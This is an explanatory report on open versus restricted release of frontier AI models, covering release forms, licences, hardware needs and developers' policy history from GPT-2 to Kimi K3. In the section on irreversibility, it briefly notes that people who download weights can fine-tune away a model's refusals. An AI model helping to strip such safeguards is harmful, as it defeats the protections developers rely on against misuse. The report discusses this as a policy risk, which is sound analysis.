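# Open and restricted release of frontier AI models: arguments, policies and effects on developers and users

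## What are the ways to release an AI model?

Releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model means letting people outside the organisation that built it use it. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, runs its best models on its own servers and sells access to them, as do Anthropic and Google. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies, sell access too, but they also publish their models as files that anyone can download. Developers share some models only with a few approved partners and keep others for internal use. The choice matters most for frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time or close to it, because a model that helps one person find and repair a software flaw may help another person exploit it.

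Supporters of wide release argue that it lets outsiders check the technology, build on it and share in its benefits. Critics answer that nobody can stop a harmful use once a capable model is available to everyone. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "open". In the law-review article *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma call the division of AI into open and closed a dangerous oversimplification that policymakers inherited from software.

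### Weights, training and running a model

A language model consists of a short computer program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that hold what the model has learned. The weights are arbitrary at the start of training. The developer has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of such predictions, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. Further rounds of training, on chosen examples and graded answers, teach it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The whole process takes months and a great deal of computing, and the finished weights are stored in a file.

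To run a model, a computer splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and combines them with the weights in a long chain of multiplications to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This computer must hold the weights in memory, but the user doesn't need a copy. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the text goes to a data centre and the answer comes back, so OpenAI can log the exchange, screen it with other programs, or close the user's account.

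Developers can guard against harmful use by training a model to refuse harmful requests and by adding filters and account checks to the service that hosts it. A person who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a DeepSeek risk policy from December 2026 that accounts for this difference. The company assesses its hosted service and its downloads separately, and before it publishes a model, it tests the model without the service's filters.

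So "open" runs together who may use a model and what they receive. Almost anyone may use ChatGPT, yet its users receive only outputs, and the weights of the models behind it stay closed. Meta, the owner of Facebook, did the opposite with its first Llama model in early 2023. It sent the weights to researchers who had applied and whom it had approved, so that few people could use the model but those few received all of it. (About a week later somebody posted the files publicly.)

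### The forms of release

Every model begins in internal deployment, where only the developer's staff can use it. They test it and often use it for programming and research. Some versions stay internal. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot AI compared two versions of its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a set of hard cybersecurity problems. The unrestricted version solved 90.5% of them. Moonshot instead released the version it had trained without cybersecurity data, which solved 81%.

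Under restricted access, a developer lets selected outsiders use a model after checking who they are, and the model runs on the developer's or a partner's servers. OpenAI restricts part of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, in this way. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, so one model can be released in two ways at once.

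Public hosted access lets customers use a model without being selected by the developer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is a current example. Customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. They can steer it with instructions but cannot change it. Fine-tuning is additional training that changes how an existing model behaves. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private variant and keeps it on its own servers. A company might use this to teach a model its house style or its system for sorting complaints. OpenAI opened GPT-4.1 to hosted fine-tuning in 2025. That model is now well behind the frontier, and developers often don't offer fine-tuning for their newest models.

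Developers who release a model's weights for download give users a copy of the model itself. The most recent large example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot offered through its API from 23 October 2026 and released as downloadable weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A full open-source release adds what others need to study and repeat the model's development, especially the training code and either the training data or a detailed description of it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released its Olmo 3 models this way in November 2025, including the training data. Those models are much smaller than the frontier models of their day, and no frontier developer publishes this much.

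The table shows what the developer keeps and what the user gets under each form of release. The bottom two rows cover copies of the model that people other than the developer run.

| Form of release | Developer can monitor use | Developer can refuse users or requests | Developer can patch | Developer can revoke | User can inspect | User can alter | User can run privately | User can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
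| Internal deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No outside users | No outside users | No outside users | No outside users |
| Restricted access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outputs only | By instructions only | No | Outputs only |
| Public hosted access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outputs only | By instructions only | No | Outputs only |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, including the training examples | Yes | Yes | Outputs only | Within the developer's service | No | Outputs only |
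| Downloadable weights | No | No | Only by publishing a new version | No | Weights | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes |
| Full open source | No | No | Only by publishing a new version | No | Weights, code and data or a full account of them | Yes, and can rebuild it | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes |

The main dividing line is between hosted fine-tuning and downloadable weights. With hosted fine-tuning and the options above it in the table, the developer keeps every power listed, however many people it admits. In practice those powers are slightly limited, because business customers often insist on contracts that stop the developer from storing their prompts, and a developer finds it harder to monitor a closed model on a partner's cloud. Users of a hosted model also depend on the developer to keep it available, whereas the developer can't take back a model they have downloaded. When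 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT overnight. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o could only complain, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers in response.

A developer can also use staged release, moving down the table in steps and checking for problems at each one. Moonshot offered Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, only through its own platform for eleven days before publishing the weights on 27 July 2026. Such an interval is a developer's last chance to find and fix faults while it still controls every copy in use.

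### Why publication cannot be undone

*Beyond the Binary*, a paper from a Brussels think tank, says that downloadable models have "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). A model's weights are an ordinary file, and anyone who has the file has a complete working model that needs no password or connection to the developer's servers. If Moonshot deleted K3 from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their models, every existing copy would still work. K3's size does little to prevent copying, since a connection of one gigabit per second can download its 1.56 terabytes in about three and a half hours.

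Others can also copy and modify released weights. Another Hugging Face user stores the K3 weight files under a separate account, together with Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* description of the model. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) published its own version on 14 August, less than three weeks after the original, with the weights converted to a number format that suits its hardware. That change is harmless, but the same freedom lets a user train a model to stop refusing requests, at what Özcan and colleagues describe as minimal cost and effort. They add that users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it for an innocent purpose, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

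A developer who finds a dangerous flaw after publishing a model's weights can release a corrected version. Careful users will adopt it, but people who want the flaw will keep the old one. Nobel and colleagues point out that laws requiring developers to monitor a model after release, or to prevent its misuse, effectively ban publishing weights, because developers who publish them cannot comply.

Hosted access is only partly reversible. The developer can stop further use through its own service, but it cannot take back an answer that has already helped someone do harm. Thieves can also steal the weights, and competitors can train their own models on a hosted model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Publishing a model "cannot be undone" in the sense that the developer cannot regain control of it. How much harm follows is a separate question, partly because an old published model matters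 less as better ones overtake it.

### What counts as open

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face proposed the best-known alternative to the labels "open" and "closed". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) places systems on a scale with six positions: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. The more open a system is, the more outsiders can examine it and contribute, and the less control the developer has over its risks. Solaiman's scale is close to the order of the table above, but it treats staged release as a separate position and has no position for hosted fine-tuning.

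Some releases are hard to place on a single line from closed to open. The first Llama was near the open end in that users received its weights, but near the closed end in that only a small circle of people got them. Nobel and colleagues instead break an AI system into eight components, each with its own degree of openness. These include computing power, data, source code, weights, the standing instructions that a service adds to each request, and the records of how the system performs. Their scheme is more accurate but less convenient, and governments have mostly not followed it. They note that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing.

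The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not supply the data. Some open-source veterans objected that nobody can properly study or rebuild a model without the data. Defenders replied that privacy and copyright law often forbid developers to share data, so a stricter rule would have excluded almost every model. Releasing the weights alone does not make a model open source under this definition, and most "open" models come with little more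 than weights.

Models also fall short in their licences. The most permissive licences in common use, such as the MIT licence, let anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Many developers start from one of these and add conditions. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a note on the release, the programmer Willison (2026) describes how Moonshot AI did this. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, the company added to the MIT licence a requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the model's name prominently. The K3 licence keeps that condition and adds another for businesses that sell access to models. If such a business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially. Internal use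 is exempt from both conditions.

A large host must therefore ask permission, so K3 is not open source under the 2024 definition. Moonshot does not claim that it is, and Willison credits the company for consistently using the term "open weight". The K3 conditions concern money and attribution. The licence's only restriction on harmful use is a general duty to obey the law.

Other developers forbid particular uses, but the effect is doubtful. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models although Meta's licence prohibited this. Licence terms can restrain companies that are easy to find and have something to lose in court, but they do very little against users whom the developer cannot identify or sue.

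### Who can run Kimi K3?

Permission to download a model is of little use to someone who cannot run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes release, which is whether the parts of a system are available, from access, which is what people need in practice to use them. It divides access into resources (chiefly computing power), technical usability, and how useful the system is for the purpose at hand. On this view, a hosted closed model can be much more accessible to an ordinary person than a published model such as K3.

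Moonshot AI says its K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the published file at 1,560.94 gigabytes, more than the 1,400 gigabytes that the parameters would fill at 4 bits (half a byte) each. Holding the file in memory takes twelve H200s, which are NVIDIA accelerators (chips built for AI calculations) with 141 gigabytes of memory each.

The difference comes from the precision of the weights. Moonshot publishes them in the MXFP4 format, which stores 4-bit numbers and one shared 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 of them. The weights therefore average 4.25 bits each and total about 1.49 terabytes. The remainder probably comes from parts of the model stored at higher precision, since NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* deployment guide lists 4 bits for most of the network and 16 bits for the rest.

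K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its weights belong to 896 separate blocks, called experts, and it uses 16 of them for each token. Only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. This saves a lot of computation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay loaded. The machine also needs memory for the text of every conversation in progress.

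Twelve accelerators are thus a theoretical minimum that nobody would use in practice, especially since the chips usually come in servers of eight. vLLM is a free program for running models, and its recipe for the H200, *Kimi-K3* (2026), uses sixteen of these chips across two servers. On newer hardware, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the simplest choice is one server with eight NVIDIA B300 or AMD MI355X accelerators, though the model "can barely fit" on the B300 server. The B200, one step older, again requires sixteen. A hobbyist could keep the weights on ordinary disks and wait a long time for each answer, but for normal use, K3 is a model for cloud companies, large firms, governments and well-equipped universities.

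Others can rent the hardware. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100 accelerators at $64 an hour, and reports that the model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. This was a single run by a company that sells the service, so it shows little more than that renting is possible. At that price, a month of continuous use costs about $46,000. On the day of the release, Willison found K3 at seven hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, mostly at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. vLLM reports a top speed of 370 tokens a second for a single user, on sixteen accelerators far newer than Hyperstack's. An hour at that speed produces 1.3 million output tokens, which a host would sell for about $20. A lone user who rents the machines therefore pays several times the hosted price. Renting makes financial sense only when many people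 share the hardware, although some organisations will pay extra for privacy or to alter the model.

Third-party hosts do that sharing. The arrangement also suits Moonshot. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), published in *Scientific American*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once Moonshot released the weights, other companies could serve the customers it could not. The licence lets Moonshot ask for something in return. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

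For the customer of such a host, K3 works much like a closed model. The host sees the prompts, can refuse them, and sets its own terms. Databricks, a data company that offers Moonshot's models to its clients, forbids them from using the outputs to build or train anything that competes with those models. Moonshot's K3 licence contains no such ban, so a client who objects can move to a host with looser terms, or download the weights and run the model independently, which takes sixteen accelerators.

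## How have developers' publication and access policies changed since 2015?

In the early 2010s, AI researchers usually published their models along with their findings. Developers shared the weights of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and OpenAI still shared those of its first GPT model in June 2018, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a survey by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk. Developers have since changed both how much of their research they publish and who may use the resulting models, often in opposite directions. In 2020, OpenAI explained in detail how it had built GPT-3 but did not release the weights. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it sold access to almost anyone but disclosed very little about how it had built the model.

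### OpenAI's early statements, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion from Elon Musk and other donors. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. It reasoned that an organisation with no need to earn a return could put the public's interest first. This policy covered research, and OpenAI, which had no models yet, did not promise to release the weights of future ones.

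OpenAI's founders wanted AI to be spread widely, but only as far as was safe. In the press release announcing OpenAI, which *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the same day, they wrote that they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording. The version now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible", without "safely".

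OpenAI's founders privately expected it to become less open. On 2 January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to his co-founders about an article on a "hard takeoff", a scenario in which an AI improves so quickly that nobody else can catch up. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one, so OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and Musk replied "Yup" to his view that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

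The exchange became public in March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) quoted it in reply to a lawsuit in which Musk accused the company of abandoning its original purpose. In the main text of its reply, OpenAI ended the quotation before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". UPI (2024) printed the remark in full. The early openness therefore also had a practical motive, because OpenAI was competing with Google for researchers, and researchers like to publish.

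OpenAI gave a public version of the forecast in its Charter of April 2018. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research at the time, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It also expected to share more work on safety, policy and standards. The Charter does not give competition or cost as a reason to publish less, though both came up as reasons within five years.

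### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on the forecast in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the text of eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs in fluent English, though it needed a few attempts to do this well. On familiar topics, about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code because people might use them to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model instead.

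OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. In February, it set no schedule for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, it adopted the term "staged release" and planned to publish larger versions one at a time, studying each before publishing the next.

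| Parameters | Released in 2019 | What OpenAI published with it | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February | Research paper and code for generating text | Not reported |
| 355 million | May | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | Six-month report and a template agreement for sharing models | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November | Updated report and a stronger detector | 6.91 |

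(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later corrected them.)

Between stages, OpenAI let four outside groups study the larger models under a non-commercial agreement. Cornell University tested whether people believed the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism tested what extremists could do with the models. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. OpenAI chose these partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report, proposes that a neutral board make that choice in future, partly because auditors might otherwise fear losing their access if they published unflattering results.

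### What the studies of GPT-2 found

Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue real articles from the *New York Times*, picked out the better results and asked people to judge them. In one group, 72% found the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. OpenAI reported this in August and said such results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

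Hand-picking makes a model's output look better than it usually is, so Kreps and McCain repeated the work with an automatic process, closer to how a spammer would operate. The scores in the table come from this second study. Many participants noticed errors in the text but explained them away because the story sounded plausible. Scores rose clearly between the 355 million and 774 million parameter models, but the 1.5 billion parameter model scored only 0.19 points higher. OpenAI treated that small increase as a reason to release the full model. In November it was judging how much more convincing the text would get, rather than how convincing it was, as it had in August. This was an early use of what people now call marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do without it.

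Detecting machine-written text went less well. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the GPT-2 release, describes a simple detector that compared word frequencies. It correctly sorted human from machine text 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest; guessing would score 50%. A better detector, a fine-tuned language model, reached about 95%. Its accuracy depended heavily on how the text had been generated, and an adversary could choose a method the detector had not been trained on.

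Even 95% accuracy is too low for most uses. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human-written. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, the detector would wrongly flag only 990 posts.

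The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist. The models produced consistent propaganda for each. An existing detector missed nearly all of it, but it also almost never flagged human writing. The group therefore suggested running the detector on an account's whole output. If it flags even one or two posts in a hundred, investigators have reason to suspect that a language model is writing the account's posts.

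OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Its staff found people discussing how to use the model for spam and phishing but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it, and most of those people seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussion had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that a state agency or a skilled criminal group would not have discussed its plans on a public forum. They also knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

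By then, withholding the model was achieving less and less. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most kept their versions private, but shortly after the August release two master's students at Brown University published theirs. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They stressed that the students had no previous experience with language models, and argued that others could easily do the same and that defenders needed such models to build detectors. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November (Synced, 2019), when larger models from other developers were already public.

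### What the critics said

Many academics objected from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote a day after the announcement that specialists in language processing had mostly reacted badly. They saw nothing special in the model and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, told the company on Twitter that it was doing the "opposite of open" (quoted by Packt Hub). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that OpenAI had published a list of possible harms without rigorously assessing them, and that keeping the model from academics stopped independent researchers from doing so. EFF added that powerful actors could build their own version anyway.

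Hugh Zhang made the most developed case for releasing GPT-2 widely in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as forged photographs. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing they exist does not protect anyone, whereas deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. For example, people have learned to distrust strange pictures because Photoshop is so common. In his view, a wide release of GPT-2 would similarly teach people to be wary of generated text. Zhang accepted a short delay for some deceptive technologies, provided that the developer committed to a release date.

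A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake material had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument also covers only deception, so it doesn't support publishing a model that can find software flaws or help design a pathogen, which are the abilities that worry developers now.

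OpenAI's view of the facts is now close to the critics'. In *Our principles* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the fear about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited the episode with leading the company to "iterative deployment", in which it releases each new level of capability so that society can adapt before the next. The episode is weak evidence for or against staged release in general. GPT-2 did little visible harm after November 2019, which suggests that it was not very dangerous, but we can't infer from this whether a nine-month delay would have helped if the model had been dangerous.

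### GPT-3 and the move to an API

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper detailing the design, size and training data sources of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time the company did not release the model's weights. On 11 June it began selling approved developers access to GPT-3 through an API. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) described this as the organisation's first step into the corporate world.

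OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over open weights for GPT-3. First, sales would help pay for its research. Second, the model was so large and costly to run that few people outside big companies could have used the weights. Third, OpenAI could cut off harmful users of an API. In 2019 OpenAI had cited only the risk of misuse as its reason for withholding GPT-2. A year later, when it had a for-profit arm with investors, it listed revenue first.

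OpenAI expanded access to GPT-3 but kept it limited. By September 2020, it had received tens of thousands of applications for the API, and it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, its main investor, for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI removed the API's waiting list in November 2021.

The paper gave enough information for others to try to build an equivalent. In 2022 Meta released OPT, a family of models up to the size of GPT-3, along with their training code. Google released the weights of Switch-C, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and BigScience, a large international project, was training BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge welcomed these releases as a check on a few companies' power to decide who could use such tools, but noted that Meta and Google still kept most of their AI private. Meta gave the largest OPT model only to researchers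 who applied for it, and later used the same arrangement for LLaMA.

### Leaks, licences and GPT-4

Weights released only to a selected group can leak. In 2022 the British company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman uses this case in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* to show that a staged release needs protection against leaks.

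To prevent misuse, Meta announced the first LLaMA in February 2023 under a non-commercial research licence and approved access case by case. The model leaked about a week later, and hobbyists soon had the smaller versions running on laptops. Meta said it would keep sharing its models with researchers despite attempts to get around the approval process.

In July 2023, Meta stopped approving researchers individually and released the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed nearly everyone to use them commercially. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, a requirement that mostly affected Meta's largest competitors. Meta argued that many outside developers would find and fix problems faster than one company could. It held back a version with 34 billion parameters because it had not had time to test it properly for harmful behaviour.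 Meta also disclosed less about the training data than it had before. The first LLaMA paper listed each source and its share of the total, while the Llama 2 paper described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

OpenAI went further in that direction with GPT-4, released in March 2023. ChatGPT, launched the previous November, had already given millions of people access to OpenAI's models, and paying subscribers got GPT-4 at once. But GPT-4's technical report left out the model's size, design, training data, training method and computing power, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge the next day that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. Companies rarely rank their motives in public, especially with the less flattering one first, so his statement is unusually direct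 evidence of why OpenAI withheld the details. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past.

### Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and OpenAI in 2025

Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT and nearly every later language model, in 2017. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had made publication much harder. According to current and former staff, it could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Staff gave competition as the reason, and said DeepMind had blocked papers that would have helped competitors or made Google's Gemini models look bad. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and still released hundreds of papers a year. The report relies largely on unnamed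 sources, but it is consistent with what other developers were doing.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was moving the other way. It published the weights of V3, a strong general model, at Christmas 2024, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 came with the permissive MIT licence and a paper on how DeepSeek had trained it, but DeepSeek did not release the training data. Until then, developers of the best reasoning models had withheld both the weights and most of the method. A week after R1's release, NVIDIA's market value briefly fell by more than half a trillion dollars. According to RedMonk, the market first became aware of the financial impact of open-weight models when DeepSeek released V3, 33 days before that fall.

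DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained the policy to a Chinese interviewer in 2024. He thought secrecy gave only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving field, because even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He saw his company's staff as its lasting strength and thought publishing helped to attract good people. Sutskever made the same point about recruitment in 2016.

Altman responded within days. Asked on Reddit on 31 January whether OpenAI would release weights, he wrote that it had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that not all his colleagues agreed and open source was not the company's top priority. Nobel and colleagues treat the remark as a sign that a leading advocate of closed models was changing. On 5 August, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They have about 117 and 21 billion parameters and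 use the permissive Apache licence. OpenAI said that it wanted to help people who could not afford hosted models or could not send their data to one, and that it wanted the world to build on American technology. Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, saying that published weights cannot be recalled.

OpenAI now publishes the weights of models below the frontier but not those of its best model, so it has not returned to its 2019 policy. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, it launched the more capable GPT-5 without publishing its weights. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the strongest cybersecurity abilities of some models for vetted users.

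### Meta's changes of policy

For about two years after Llama 2, Meta was the main defender of open weights among large American companies. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta loses little by giving models away because it earns its money from advertising rather than from selling access to them. He said that if outsiders build their tools around Llama, Meta benefits from their improvements and avoids depending on a rival's closed system. He also argued that open models are safer because more people can examine them.

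He qualified this in a July 2025 letter about "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability. He wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then, Meta had released two Llama 4 models but not the largest, Behemoth, whose weights it never published.

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first closed flagship model. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, Meta added it to Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses without releasing the weights, a paper on its design or an account of its training. Outside researchers could therefore learn less about it than about any Llama model, even though hundreds of millions of people could use it. RedMonk quotes a description of the model as "not suitable for open sourcing", which could refer to its risks or its value.

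Meta partly reversed course in August 2026 when it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, under the Apache licence. It said the weights were "coming soon", but before releasing them it announced a newer version and promised those weights soon too. At the beginning of September, RedMonk was still waiting for them and for a promised release of Spark itself.

### How much developers disclose

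The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group led from Stanford University has compiled since 2023. The researchers award a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model, such as where the training data came from, how much computing power training took, and how people use the product. Companies averaged 37 points in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that December, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that the average had dropped to 40. IBM scored 95, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

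Part of the drop occurred because the researchers made some questions harder in 2025 and added companies they had not scored before, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their products, the same subjects that the GPT-4 report left out. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, repeats these figures and adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their newest models or training datasets.

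Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee a high transparency score. IBM publishes its weights and explains how it made them, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all scored poorly in 2025 despite publishing theirs. Researchers can test how a downloaded model behaves, but they cannot work out from its weights whose books it was trained on or how many people have been harmed by using it.

### Safety, competition or cost?

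OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish less about their best models than they once did. Policies on releasing weights have varied more. OpenAI stopped releasing its models' weights in 2020 and resumed for some models in 2025. Meta began releasing weights in 2023 but withheld those of its flagship model in 2026. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. Chinese developers started releasing weights from 2023 onwards, but some have since added conditions. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 is stricter than its licence for K2. In 2026, Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence and a far larger version under commercial restrictions. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some form.

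Safety concerns best explain OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. The company had no product to protect, it paid for studies of the risks, and it published the model when those studies found little risk. Publicity may also have been a motive, as critics suspected, but a company that only wanted attention had no need to spend nine months negotiating with universities. Safety concerns also explain several later delays and omissions, such as the unreleased version of Llama 2 and the postponement of gpt-oss.

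Concern about misuse only partly explains the decline in published research. It gives a developer good reason to withhold its weights and perhaps its training methods, since these could help others build a dangerous model. It gives much less reason to hide where the training data came from or how many people use the product. Copyright lawsuits and the wish to keep information from rivals explain that secrecy better, and insiders cited competition in the cases of GPT-4 and DeepMind.

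Cost matters most from GPT-3 onward. OpenAI needed revenue to train larger models, and it is hard to charge for a model that customers can download for free. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Developers that give models away usually earn their money from other products and services. NVIDIA sells chips, Alibaba sells cloud services, and Meta sells advertising.

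Competition can also push developers to open their models. A company that is behind has few customers to lose and can gain users, recruits and influence by publishing. This fits Meta in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. xAI published the weights of its Grok-1 model in March 2024, when it trailed OpenAI and less than three weeks after Musk sued OpenAI over its secrecy. OpenAI released gpt-oss only after DeepSeek showed that developers would otherwise build on Chinese models.

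Meta's decision in 2026 doesn't fit this pattern well. Llama 4 had disappointed many users, so Meta was behind when it kept Muse Spark closed, and its income still came from advertising. Meta may have decided that such an expensive model was worth more if kept secret, or it may have feared that competitors would distil it. RedMonk believes this fear has made American developers more reluctant to publish weights. Zuckerberg's warning about superintelligence suggests a safety motive, but Meta has published too little about Spark for outsiders to tell how much safety influenced the decision.

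## What are the arguments for broad release?

Most current arguments for publishing weights appear in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories asked the United States government on 24 July to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, four days after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese ones. They argue that published weights let more people check a model and build on it, give customers control, increase competition, help people defend against cyberattacks, and prevent power from concentrating among a few. OpenAI separately argues for offering hosted products to the public, on the grounds that society and developers both learn from seeing a model in use.

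These benefits require different degrees of openness. James Landay, director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), agrees with the letter's aim but thinks it doesn't go far enough. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he says that people can run a model with its weights, but need the training data and code to learn why it behaves as it does and to build the next one. Other benefits require only API access.

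### Who signed the letter, and what it concedes

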